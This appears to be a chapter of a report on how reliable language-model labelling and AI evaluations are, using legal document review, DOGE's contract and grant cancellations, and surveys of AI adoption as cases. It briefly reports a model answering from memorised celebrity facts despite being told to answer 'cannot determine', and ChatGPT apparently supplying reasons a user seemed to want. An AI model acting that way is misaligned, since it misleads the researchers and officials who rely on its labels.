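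On protests, the uncorrected labels were the most accurate, because the model's bias was smaller than the random error that a sample of 450 introduces. A researcher can't count on this, because the tweet data looked no different, yet its uncorrected labels gave an estimate with the wrong sign. The confidence interval from uncorrected labels also ignores their bias. Baumann and colleagues found that corrections greatly reduced false positives but increased missed differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and model labels without correction. If a corrected result shows no difference, the sample may therefore just have been too small.

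### Mistakes in the human labels

These corrections assume the human labels are correct. If the people who labelled the 500 documents missed one in six of the real positives, the true share would be nearly 29%, but the method would still give 24% with a margin of 3.2 points. *Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026) lists reasons to doubt human labels, including fatigue, subjectivity and inconsistency over time, and cites an estimate that 33% to 46% of crowd workers use language models to do the work. Averaging several people's labels removes errors only if there are many people and their errors are balanced in both directions.

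Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, add another layer of correction. Ordinary labellers label the sample, and an expert labels part of it. The expert's labels are used to correct the ordinary ones, and the corrected labels are used to correct the model's. In simulations, this gave errors 10% to 17% smaller than using the expert's labels alone, when the ordinary labels were informative. The expert has to see some cases on which the labellers agreed, chosen with a known probability, because two people can make the same mistake. The method still assumes that the expert is right.

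### Labels from memory

People and models can also make the same mistake, one that looks like a correct answer. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) tested whether models label a text using memorized facts about the person it names. They wrote short texts using the names of 995 famous people and gave the models the same texts with unknown names. When a text contradicted the facts about the celebrity, for example by describing a namesake as a plumber in Winnipeg, none of the three models used the memorized facts.

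The results differed when the text gave no relevant information, for example when it said only that the person had joined a choir. The prompt told the models to answer "cannot determine" in such cases. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed no reliance on memory here, but GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often for the celebrity's name than for an invented one, and the celebrity's age group 14.9 points more often. Of these labels, 98.6% were true of the celebrity, but nothing in the text supported them.

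Labelling a text as mentioning a person's occupation when it doesn't can bias statistics, because models make this error only with names they recognise. A study of how often news reports mention people's occupations would wrongly find that reports about famous people do so more often. Checking the labels against an encyclopaedia wouldn't reveal the error, because the occupations are correct, and a human labeller who knows the celebrity might make the same mistake. Promising the models a bonus for specific answers made the problem worse by 12.4 points. Replacing names with a placeholder eliminated it, as did a sentence warning that the person may only share a famous name, but both changes affected how well the models labelled gender.

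### Competing definitions

Even perfect labels depend on how the concept is defined. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) collected rival definitions of six concepts, such as protest, terrorism and hate speech, from published datasets and studies. Two definitions of protest, for example, differ on whether labour strikes count. Three models labelled the same texts under each definition, and then under paraphrases that changed the wording but not the rules.

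Changing the definition altered 2.9% to 61.0% of the labels, depending on the concept and the model, compared with 1.4% to 22.2% for a paraphrase. The 61.0% was for fake news, where the texts were single sentences that lacked the information some definitions require, so it is weak evidence of how a model handles ordinary documents. Replacing the 2021 version of one organisation's definition of protest with the 2024 version lowered the share of texts that counted as protests by 1.7 to 8.5 percentage points.

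A hand-labelled sample can't settle which definition is right, because the people who label it have to follow one of them. Many published studies don't say which definition they used. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, reviewed 50 measurement tasks that researchers gave to language models in papers from eight leading journals. For 29 tasks, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it. For eight, they reported no check of the labels.

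The margin of 3.2 points in the worked example allows for the model's errors but not for the choice of how to define rudeness. If the hospital is unsure whether a curt but accurate answer counts as rude, it can run the model with both definitions, label a sample under each and report both totals.

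## Why do some reported gains disappear when the comparison is checked?

In June 2026 the American law firm Redgrave compared two ways of finding the relevant documents in a large collection. A generative tool built on a language model found 88% of them, while an older process, in which a trained classifier picked documents for a team of reviewers, found 64%. In October, two researchers reworked Redgrave's data and concluded that the generative tool had no advantage. The gain disappeared because the two methods had been doing different jobs in the June comparison, not because anyone had miscalculated.

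### How technology-assisted review works

In an American lawsuit, each side must hand over "responsive" documents, meaning those that answer the other side's requests. A large case can involve millions of files, and keyword searches have the weakness that Blair and Maron found. Technology-assisted review uses a trained classifier instead. A federal judge first approved this method in 2012, relying on two studies, as Grossman, Cormack and Baron recount in the National Law Review's *Does the LLMperor Have New Clothes?* (2024). In those studies, some versions did at least as well as reading every document, with far less work.

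In the simplest version, people label a set of documents and the classifier sorts the rest. In continuous active learning, people label documents during the search. In *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, Cormack and Grossman (2015) describe a version they devised that needs only one relevant document to start. The program adds 100 random documents and temporarily treats them as irrelevant, which nearly all of them will be if relevant documents are rare. It trains a classifier on the words in these 101 documents, scores the whole collection and shows a reviewer the document with the highest score. The reviewer marks it relevant or not, and the program adds that label to its training set, draws another 100 random documents and trains again. Each batch for review is a tenth larger than the last, rounded up, and the process continues until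 the reviewers have found enough relevant documents.

Learning from reviewers' judgments largely removes the need to guess search terms. Once a reviewer marks a memo about the "air truck" as relevant, "air" and "truck" count in favour of every other document that contains them. On four requests from a 2009 research contest, with a collection of more than half a million emails, an earlier form of the method found 75% of the relevant documents after people had reviewed 6,000 to 11,000 documents.

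### Redgrave's result

Redgrave used 45,004 documents from a public archive of opioid industry records. A document was responsive only if it contained evidence that someone had complied with, violated or recklessly disregarded American rules on drug marketing and controlled substances, so mentioning opioid sales was not enough.

One lawyer wrote prompts for aiR for Review, a generative tool from the legal software company Relativity, and the tool labelled every document. For comparison, Relativity's older active learning tool ranked the documents, and a team of 24 reviewers read 34,409 of them in that order. Cimplifi, the company that supplied the reviewers, says in *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) that they did not know they were part of a study. An expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing how either method had labelled them,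 and marked 73 as responsive. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Redgrave published.

| | Generative tool | Older tool with reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Documents in the sample marked responsive | 224 | 120 |
| Of those, responsive according to the expert | 64 | 47 |
| Recall | 87.7% | 64.4% |
| Precision | 28.6% | 39.2% |
| Hours of human work | 18 | 1,123 |

The gap in recall is too large to be chance. The 95% interval is 77.9% to 94.2% for the generative tool and 52.3% to 75.3% for the older process.

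Keeling, the study's lead author, argues in *Results Are In*, a summary for Relativity's website, that the extra false alarms are often worth accepting because a missed document can change a case. He also warns that the study is not a benchmark for every lawsuit. The advertisement for the report, Relativity's *Putting Gen AI to the Test*, leads with a 98% reduction in review hours.

### The same job for both tools

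In the older process, a document counted as found only if the classifier ranked it high enough and a reviewer then marked it responsive. The generative tool's results had no human review, so every document it flagged counted. In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) calculated what each tool would have scored with and without this review. They could do this because reviewers had later labelled the remaining 10,595 documents too.

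| | Generative tool | Older tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents the tool selected | about 10,100 | 34,409 |
| Recall if reviewers make the final decision | 59.5% | 64% |
| Recall if the tool makes the final decision | 88% | 97.2% |

Redgrave compared the generative tool without the filter (88%) to the older tool with it (64%). When reviewers make the final decision for both tools, the older one leads by 4.5 points. That difference is three or four documents in the sample and could easily be due to chance.

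Manual screening raises precision but lowers recall, because reviewers discard some responsive documents along with the irrelevant ones. Both sides already knew this. Grossman and Cormack had made the same point some years earlier, in reply to a defence of human review by Keeling and others.

The 97.2% is less impressive than it looks, because reaching it would mean handing over all 34,409 documents that the older tool had selected for review. That is 76% of the collection, and a random sample of that size would have contained about 76% of the responsive documents. The generative tool reached 88% with 22% of the collection. Cormack and Grossman accept that using the older tool this way would probably cost too much. The figure still shows that the older tool found nearly all of the documents. It ranked about 71 of the expert's 73 high enough for a reviewer to read, and the reviewers rejected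 24 of those.

The comparison of hours has the same fault as the comparison of recall. The generative tool's 18 hours don't include time to read the 10,100 documents it flagged, which Keeling describes as documents for people to look at. The reviewers read between 31 and 40 documents an hour, depending on whether the 1,123 hours include the later labelling. At that pace, checking the flagged documents would take 250 to 330 hours. The total saving would then be 70% to 75%, which is large but well below 98%.

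### Disagreement between reviewers

The expert and the reviewers often disagreed about what was responsive. In the sample, both marked 48 documents as responsive, the expert marked another 25, and the reviewers marked another 76. Researchers measure agreement with overlap (the Jaccard index), the number of documents that both marked divided by the number that at least one marked. Here it is 48 / (48 + 25 + 76), or 0.322.

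If the reviewers make the final decision and would reject 25 of the expert's 73 documents, recall cannot exceed 48/73, or 66%, however good the search is. The older process reached 64%, so it lost about one document because of the ranking and 25 because the reviewers disagreed with the expert.

An overlap of 0.322 is within the range of 0.158 to 0.350 that Cormack and Grossman cite for pairs of professional reviews in other projects. When one archivist judged the same documents at different times, the overlap was 0.602 to 0.806. F1 equals twice the overlap divided by one plus the overlap, so a person scored against their own earlier judgments would get an F1 of 75% to 89%. No tool can reliably score higher than that against a single expert.

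Redgrave's expert also changed ten of his judgments to responsive after his blind review. He had looked again at 151 documents that he had rejected and the generative tool had flagged, this time with the tool's reasons and citations. Keeling takes this as a sign that the tool can help an expert. Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, an analysis for the trade publication Legal IT Insider, points out that nobody showed the expert arguments against documents he had accepted. Every change could therefore only favour the tool. No second expert checked whether the tool's reasons were correct or merely persuasive. The changes do not affect the published recall figures, which use the blind judgments.

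Cameron reports that the older process's own quality check, a standard sample of the documents the team had set aside, gave a recall of 100%. Measured against the expert's judgments, recall was 64%. When a reviewer wrongly rejects a document, it drops out of the count of responsive documents, so the check cannot detect the mistake. The check measured only whether the tool had found the documents the reviewers would accept, and it had found nearly all of them. Blair and Maron's lawyers were similarly confident, for a similar reason. In *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024) argue that a recall estimate is meaningful only if the people who judge the sample are independent of the process they are testing.

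### A classifier trained on 2,000 labels

Cormack and Grossman also tested a realistic way to use a classifier, since nobody would realistically hand over 34,409 documents without checking them. In their 2016 scalable version of continuous active learning, people label a fixed number of documents and the software sorts the rest. They trained it on 2,000 of the reviewers' labels and left out the expert's sample. Over twenty runs with different documents to label, the average result was within sampling error of the generative tool's.

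Relativity's tool sorts documents into several grades. A strict setting counts only "responsive" and "highly responsive" documents. The headline recall of 88% requires a broad setting, which also counts "marginal" documents and ones where the tool reported an error. The figures for overlap with the expert come from Cormack and Grossman, and the F1 scores are calculated from those figures.

| Compared with the expert | Overlap | F1 |
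|---|---|---|
| Generative tool, strict setting | 0.421 | 59% |
| Classifier trained on 2,000 labels | 0.361 | 53% |
| Reviewers | 0.322 | 49% |
| Generative tool, broad setting | 0.275 | 43% |

The classifier agreed with the expert more often than the reviewers did, even though it was trained on their labels. This is possible because careless mistakes in both directions partly cancel out in training. Preparation took less than an hour, and training the classifier and running it on the whole collection then took eight seconds on ordinary hardware. The 2,000 labels would have taken the reviewers 50 to 65 hours.

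### What remains of the generative tool's advantage

Cormack and Grossman devised the method that matched the generative tool, and they have argued with Keeling before, so they are not neutral either. Their article also covers only one lawsuit, one team of reviewers and one set of prompts. The 45,004 documents are a small, non-random part of a collection of 1.4 million. The opioid cases drew heavy news coverage and commentary, and a language model may have been trained on it. That kind of training would help less in an obscure contract dispute.

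Their data still provide a good case for the generative tool. On the strict setting, it overlapped with the expert more than anything else they measured, including the reviewers, though with only 73 responsive documents its lead over the classifier could be luck. It needed 18 hours of one lawyer's time and no labels. With a human filter, it would have given reviewers about 10,100 documents to read instead of 34,409, while losing three or four responsive documents in the sample. Better use of the older method could also achieve some of that saving, since Cormack and Grossman found that their own version of continuous active learning did better than both of Relativity's tools however many documents reviewers read. But a firm that would otherwise start from nothing could reasonably choose the generative tool.

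Price could settle the matter, but outsiders don't know what it is. Relativity's subscriptions include some use, and the company charges for anything beyond that. When Cormack and Grossman asked how much use was included and what extra use cost, the company declined to say. The cost matters more for the full 1.4 million documents because each document adds to the cost of running a language model, while the cost of writing prompts or labelling 2,000 documents stays the same whatever the size of the collection.

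Neither Redgrave nor Relativity appears to have published a reply by early December 2026. Redgrave did give Cormack and Grossman its data and help them understand it, and nobody could have found the problem without that.

The other side in a lawsuit may never get to check a review's error rates. In Schulte v. LinkedIn, a 2026 California case, the plaintiffs asked for the error rates of LinkedIn's review, which had used the same Relativity tool. According to Berger, in *AI-Assisted Disclosure*, an article for the law firm Burges Salmon, the court refused because the plaintiffs had no evidence of a specific fault in the process. It's hard to see how they could have found such evidence without the error rates.

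### Unequal tasks

Redgrave's mistake is easy to make, because a new tool often does only part of what the old process did. The comparison of otto-SR's two days with 12 work-years of systematic reviewing had the same fault. When the hospital compares the time a model takes to label its 10,000 letters with the time clerks take to label them and correct each other's work, only the clerks' time includes checking.

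The error can also favour the older method, as when nobody counts the documents that a keyword search missed.

### Weak baselines

A reported gain also depends on how well the researchers set up the methods they compare against. Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026), in *Beyond Top-K*, asked 51 questions about a 780-page financial report from the Indian state of Gujarat. They compared several standard search methods with their own agent, which searches the text for words and then opens the surrounding lines. Every method used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced, to write the answers.

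The agent answered 58.8% of the questions correctly. Embedding search scored 15.7% when it passed the model eight passages per question, and 35.3% when it passed 16. Most of the report is long tables, and a figure's year and unit often appear only in a heading many lines above it. The unit may be the lakh (100,000) or the crore (10 million), so a passage without its heading can leave a number ambiguous by a factor of 100. Retrieving more passages makes it more likely that the right heading is included.

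| Alternative | Its score | The agent's lead | Could the lead be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search, 8 passages | 15.7% | 43.1 points | Very unlikely |
| Embedding search, 16 passages | 35.3% | 23.5 points | Unlikely |
| BM25, 8 passages | 51.0% | 7.8 points | Yes |

The agent beat BM25 by four questions and cost nearly three times as much per question. Tamang and colleagues point this out themselves and say that anyone choosing a system should take BM25 seriously. If they had reported only the first row, readers would have seen a method almost four times as accurate as the one it was compared with.

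A baseline can also be out of date. Redgrave's older tool was an earlier product from the same vendor, and a method published a decade ago did better. Sometimes the baseline is a long-outdated language model, as when Walmart's fine-tuned encoder beat GPT-3.5.

### Test documents that shaped the prompt

A prompt usually goes through many versions. If the person writing it checks each version against the test documents and keeps the best one, the final score includes some luck. Suppose the hospital writes 20 prompts that are all equally good and would each label 80% of its letters correctly in the long run. If it tries each prompt on the same 100 letters, the scores will vary by about four points either way by chance, and if the prompts' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 87%. The extra seven points will vanish on the next batch of letters. In practice, the prompts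 would tend to fail on the same letters, so the inflation would be smaller. With 1,000 test letters, the inflation would be at most two or three points.

Researchers can guard against this by setting the test documents aside before writing the first prompt and using them only once, at the end. In *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues looked for this precaution in 229 studies, collected up to December 2025, that tested language models on steps of systematic reviews. For all but one of their 440 tests (99.8%), the studies did not report locking the test set before improving the prompts.

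Some studies may have done this without reporting it, so readers can't tell which scores include luck. Lai and colleagues rated the risk of bias as low in 60.6% of their assessments of the studies' methods, so they don't regard the whole field as unsound. But the studies also reported poorly on other details needed to repeat a test. On a scale from 0 to 1, they averaged 0.30 for describing the model and 0.12 for describing the study protocol. The most common claim, made in 64.8% of the tests, was that the model outperformed whatever the researchers compared it with. Nearly half of the tests came with a claim that the model was ready for practical use, almost always with qualifications.

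Outsiders can't check the Redgrave study for this fault, because the firm has kept its prompts, and the way it developed them, confidential.

The test can also change during a study. Tamang and colleagues began with 25 questions, on which no method was significantly better than any other. They then added questions in two batches because the first set had left out wide tables and most of the report's pages. Embedding search scored 24.0% on the first set, 16.7% after the first addition and 15.7% after the second. The researchers chose the new questions without running them first, but they knew they were filling gaps where embedding search is weak. They advise readers to treat the final result as one they had looked for.

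### Averages that hide hard cases

An average depends on the mix of cases in the test, which may differ from a user's own. The agent in the Gujarat test answered 58.8% of the 51 questions correctly, but it got 71% of those that needed a single printed figure and 44% of those that needed arithmetic on several. Nearly half of the questions needed only a single figure. An accountant who mostly needs differences and ratios would get a much lower accuracy than the average, although the arithmetic score comes from only nine questions. The cardiac registry study had the same problem, because questions that applied to few patients barely affected its overall accuracy.

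An average score can also hide how systems handle unanswerable questions. Five of the 51 questions had no answer in the report, yet embedding search gave an answer to four of them, and the agent and BM25 each gave an answer to two. Each such answer lowers the overall score by two points, the same as failing to find a figure, though a made-up figure in a set of accounts could do far more harm than a blank.

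An average can even include a complete failure. Cormack and Grossman describe a well-known test in which a classifier sorted Reuters news stories into 103 subjects. Its average F1 was a respectable 0.619, but it scored roughly zero on two subjects because the training stories contained no examples of them. Cormack and Grossman note that lawyers are unlikely to find comfort in a tool's average record if it fails in their own case. In their own 2015 tests, they therefore compared the methods on each request as well as on average.

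## What does hype-driven deployment look like, and how common is it?

Redgrave at least compared its new tool with an old one. In March 2025, Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) staff working at two American government agencies used language models to help choose contracts and grants to cancel, and they seem not to have checked first how often the models were right. President Trump had created DOGE, a cost-cutting body, in January, and Elon Musk ran it at the time. An executive order of 26 February had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants.

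### Contracts for veterans' health care

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals, says it has 76,000 contracts. Reading them at 15 minutes each would take about 110 people a month of full-time work. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of health care or government, started on 17 March and finished the first version of a program to review them the next day. ProPublica (2025) obtained his code and the list of contracts it flagged.

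The program used a language model twice on each contract, first to extract fields such as the contract number and total value, then to decide whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the VA could cancel it. Both times the model received only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words. Experts told ProPublica that OpenAI's models could take more than 50 times as much text. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA had already signed a contract for.

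The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or $37 billion in total, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Anyone who sorted the list by value would have seen the same figure about 1,100 times. The program didn't need a model to find contract values, because public databases such as USASpending already hold the correct ones.

The classification depended mainly on whether a contract supported "direct patient care". The prompt described this in some detail but left other terms, such as "core medical/benefits", undefined. The model flagged internet service for VA offices because it was several steps removed from treating patients. It also flagged a contract for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. It had found none of the expected fields in that contract, so it had no evidence of a link to patient care. A "not enough information" category might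 have caught this mistake.

The model flagged more than 500 contracts because VA staff could supposedly do the work themselves. Whether they could depends on how many staff the VA has, what they can do and what outside firms charge. Contracts contain little of this information, so even a newer model that read every page could not have judged this reliably.

Lavingia revised the prompt at least once, and he thinks a colleague had probably complained that it wasn't aggressive enough. ProPublica found that the clarifications based on past errors dealt only with contracts the model had failed to flag, not ones it had flagged wrongly. Changes like these tend to raise recall and lower precision, but nobody seems to have measured either.

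Lavingia accepts that the program made mistakes, but says people reviewed every contract before the VA cancelled it and VA staff corrected the wrong values. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. The VA called the review a "commonsense precedent" and said contracting experts and senior staff check each decision several times.

If reviewers used the list only to decide where to look first, its errors wasted their time but did little other harm. Whether they used it that way depends on how freely they could disagree with it. VA employees said they sometimes had only a few hours to defend contracts that DOGE proposed cancelling earlier in the year, before Lavingia arrived. An internal email from that period limited the defence to 255 characters. The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica identified at least two dozen of them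 that the VA later cancelled, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. Outsiders can't tell whether the VA would have cancelled those contracts without the program.

### Grants for the humanities

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) funds books, archives, museum exhibitions and research. In early 2025 its staff rated every grant made since January 2021 by how closely it related to "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), which the new administration wanted to stop funding. Justin Fox of DOGE then looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked "N/A". According to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which gives one side's account of the later lawsuit, he sent ChatGPT 1,162 short descriptions with the question "Does the following relate at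 all to DEI?". The answer had to start with yes or no and give a reason in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and he testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

McMahon (2026), the judge in the lawsuit, lists some of the results in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*. ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling museum described as offering an "inclusive" experience, an edition of the laws of ancient Rome, and a project to preserve recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. McMahon suspects that ChatGPT supplied reasons because Fox seemed to want them. The question alone could explain many of the answers, because it asked whether a project related "at all" to diversity, and almost any project about history or culture does.

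Fox could have tested ChatGPT against the labels of NEH staff, who had marked these grants as having no connection with DEI and knew them better than he did. Every time ChatGPT answered yes, it contradicted the staff, and reading 50 of these disagreements would have taken an afternoon. Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, objected, writing to Fox on 1 April that a project should keep its funding if the stated reason showed no connection with DEI. Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, who led the DOGE team, rejected this. McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written the reasons, and he later testified that some of them made no sense.

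Fox had also searched grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "melting pot" and "gay", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He says he discarded this list, but McMahon includes keyword searches among the methods DOGE used to choose grants.

The accuracy of the labels made little difference to the outcome. ChatGPT's answers and the staff's ratings together produced a list of 1,057 DEI grants, none of which could be kept. DOGE then went through the roughly 460 remaining grants from the Biden years and cancelled all but about 40, bringing the total cancelled to 1,477. A grant wrongly labeled as DEI therefore lost only about a one-in-eleven chance of being kept.

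The government argued that it was lawfully carrying out the president's orders and reducing spending. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", and government lawyers suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". She noted that neither Fox nor the lawyers could name a grant Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reasoning.

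On 7 May 2026 she struck down the cancellations, ruling that they violated the constitutional protections of free speech and equal treatment and that DOGE had no legal authority over the grants. Her reasons would apply even if the classifier had been perfect. The government appealed in July. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, last updated in late August, lists the case as ongoing.

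### Deadlines and fashion

In both cases, language models clearly didn't fit the task, but the cases are weaker evidence of fashion. DOGE's staff appear to have chosen the models because they had a policy to carry out and the models were fast, not because other agencies were using them or because they wanted publicity. Lavingia said that nobody could review the contracts by hand in 30 days, and that even with code it was "not really possible".

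Fox told McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top", but Cavanaugh testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the claim was a tactic to speed things up. Pressure of this kind fits the definition of hype-driven deployment in one respect, because the cancellations would have gone ahead however badly ChatGPT performed, and a keyword list would have served almost as well.

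Companies can usually choose their own deadlines, so their mistakes may be better evidence of motive. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's technology had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, which it equated to the work of 700 full-time agents. It reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and quality had suffered. Klarna started recruiting people again but kept the assistant.

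Klarna's assistant was probably a good fit for simple questions, and most questions may have been simple. An average satisfaction score could easily have hidden poor service on the difficult ones. The announcement was good publicity for a company that later sold shares in New York, but saving money would explain the decision to use the assistant just as well.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia had less evidence for its decision. In July 2025 it said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new voice assistant had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union said that calls were increasing and that the bank was asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, reversed the cuts and admitted that its assessment had been inadequate. This case, too, looks more like careless cost-cutting than imitation.

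### Why organisations copy each other

Copying can be sensible for each organisation and still produce a bad result for all of them. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, describe people who decide in turn whether to adopt something. Each has some private evidence about whether it works, and can see what earlier people chose but not what evidence they had.

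Suppose that hospitals are deciding whether to buy a tool that doesn't work, and that each hospital's private evidence is right 70% of the time. The first hospital has a 30% chance of being misled into buying. If it buys, the second hospital also buys if its own evidence is favourable. If its evidence is unfavourable, the two signals cancel out and it tosses a coin. The chance that both buy is

0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195

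The third hospital sees two purchases, which outweigh whatever evidence it has, so it buys too, and every later hospital does the same for the same reason. If the first two hospitals make opposite choices, these cancel out and the process starts again with the third. Counting these restarts, the hospitals all end up buying the useless tool about 25% of the time. A thousand purchases would then contain little more information than the first two.

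Cascades are also fragile, because they rest on little evidence. One good published test could persuade the next hospital not to buy, and others would follow. In the model, buyers never learn how the tool worked for anyone else. Real buyers can, but only if earlier buyers measured and published their results.

*The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) explains why organisations might copy each other without evidence that a tool works. An organisation that doesn't understand a technology, or can't say exactly what it wants to achieve, tends to model itself on organisations that seem successful. This can make it look legitimate to investors, regulators and the public without making it more efficient. A manager's failed project is also probably easier to forgive if every respected competitor tried the same thing. The paper also describes government pressure as a reason organisations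 become alike, and the 30-day order is an example of such pressure.

Abrahamson (1996) argues in *Management Fashion* that managers need to appear rational and up to date, and that consultants, business schools and the business press compete to offer them techniques that look like progress. A technique can become popular and then fade because of what these suppliers promote, whether or not it works. This is a reason to be cautious about surveys of AI adoption, many of which come from firms that sell AI or advice about it.

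A technique that is useful to some organisations can be a fashion for others. In *Customization or Conformity?*, Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997) studied the adoption of total quality management, a popular programme for improving how organisations work, at more than 2,700 American hospitals. Early adopters tended to adapt the programme to their own needs and became more efficient. Later adopters tended to copy the standard version, which brought them legitimacy but less improvement.

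### What executives say about pressure

In an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives (2025), 64% said that the risk of falling behind drives investment in some technologies before they clearly understand the value. IBM reports 62% for the UK and Ireland. The question covered technology in general, so the results don't show how often this happens with language models.

Some of the pressure comes from within the company. In a later survey by IBM (2026), 80% of technology executives reported that their chief executive had ordered an AI transformation. Only 11% felt fully ready for the number of AI agents they expected to deploy in the next year. In addition, 70% said that teams were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track it, which makes it unlikely that all of it had been tested.

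About 60% of chief executives believe their board is rushing AI, according to *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026), by the consultancy BCG. BCG suggests that directors who understand AI less may be more afraid of missing out. However, The Next Web's *Most CEOs think their boards are rushing AI* points out that the survey doesn't show who is right. Some boards may be correct to push, and some chief executives may be slow.

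Surveys also differ on how strong the pressure is. Dataiku's *Global AI Confessions Report* (2026) found that 62% of chief executives have boards actively pressing for measurable results from AI, and that 80% expect their job to be at risk by the end of 2026. In BCG's *AI Radar 2026* (2026), only half of 640 chief executives thought their job depended on getting AI right. Another BCG survey found that only about a quarter were under high or very high pressure to produce profits from AI within six months. AI ranked ninth of 11 sources of stress, well below growth and costs.

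The gap comes partly from the questions, since a board can ask for results without applying much pressure. The samples also differ, and Dataiku's covered 900 chief executives of companies with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Frontier Enterprise's *6 in 7 Singapore CEOs say AI could cost them their job* (2026). Dataiku sells AI software, so a finding that executives who neglect AI may lose their jobs is useful for its sales.

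Fear of missing out doesn't prove that a purchase was a mistake. In Cisco's *How CEOs see AI in 2026* (2026), 65% of 2,500 chief executives feared that their business was missing opportunities because it had invested too little, but 60% also said that AI had exceeded their expectations in 2025. Cisco sells the equipment that AI runs on, so it benefits from these answers. If the executives are right, their fear is a reasonable response to what they have seen. To identify hype-driven deployment, a survey would have to ask what result would make the company stop using the tool. An executive who couldn't name one would be much clearer evidence of hype than one who feared missing out.

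### How often projects disappoint

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Census Bureau researchers who examined an earlier round of the survey, from 2023 and 2024, found that the most common reason for not using AI was that it didn't apply to the business, so hype had not led those firms, at least, to adopt it.

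Companies that use AI report mixed results. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. In IBM's 2025 survey, chief executives said only 25% of AI projects in the previous few years had delivered the expected return, and 16% had spread across the whole company.

These figures don't show that the other projects were unsuited to their tasks. Avoiding 500 hours of reading at £20 an hour would save the hospital £10,000, which is too little to notice in the accounts of an organisation that spends hundreds of millions. Companies can also miss an expected return because hype inflated their forecast, and the tool may still be better than what it replaced.

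Abandoned projects are even harder to interpret. In a 2025 S&P Global Market Intelligence survey of just over 1,000 organisations in North America and Europe, 42% had abandoned most of their AI projects, up from 17% a year earlier, and the average organisation had scrapped 46% of its trials before putting them into use. Some were probably fashionable projects that should never have started, while others were cheap trials that gave a clear answer. A company that abandons half of its trials is doing better than one that puts them all into use, as the VA's 1,100 identical contract values show.

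These surveys all cover AI in general, including chatbots, coding assistants and forecasting. For text tasks, the closest thing to a count is the review of journal papers by Desai and colleagues. They found that researchers often left their concept undefined, as Fox did with DEI, and sometimes reported no check of the labels. Unchecked labels may be more common in companies' internal projects, which usually don't have to satisfy expert reviewers as journal papers do, but nobody seems to have counted.

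### The claim that 95% of projects fail

The best-known estimate is much higher than any of these. *The GenAI Divide*, published in July 2025 by the NANDA group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, stated that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. News reports often shortened this to "95% of AI projects fail".

The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people from 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. People who attend such conferences are not a random sample of managers. The samples are also small, so 5% of the leaders is about eight people and 5% of the organisations is fewer than three. The report describes its figures as only directionally accurate because they are based on interviews, not company accounts.

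The 95% figure applies to AI tools built or bought for a specific task. The report gives these shares of organisations at each stage:

| Stage | Task-specific tools |
|---|---|
| Considered one | 60% |
| Ran a pilot | 20% |
| Used one successfully | 5% |

The 95% therefore includes the 80% of organisations that never ran a pilot. Of the 20% that did, a quarter succeeded. That is still low, and it happens to match the share of projects that met expectations in IBM's survey. The report's figure for successful use of general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT was about 40%.

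A tool counted as successful if users or executives said it had caused a marked and lasting improvement in productivity or profit. This definition would exclude modest but real savings, and might include gains supported only by a manager's opinion. Elsewhere the report describes judging returns six months after the pilot, which is a short time for a large organisation to change how it works.

Critics, including the technology analysts at Futuriom, also questioned the group's stake in the outcome. NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents, and the report recommends agents that can learn and remember as the way to join the successful 5%. The group's own work is meant to solve the problem the report describes, though this doesn't make the figures wrong.

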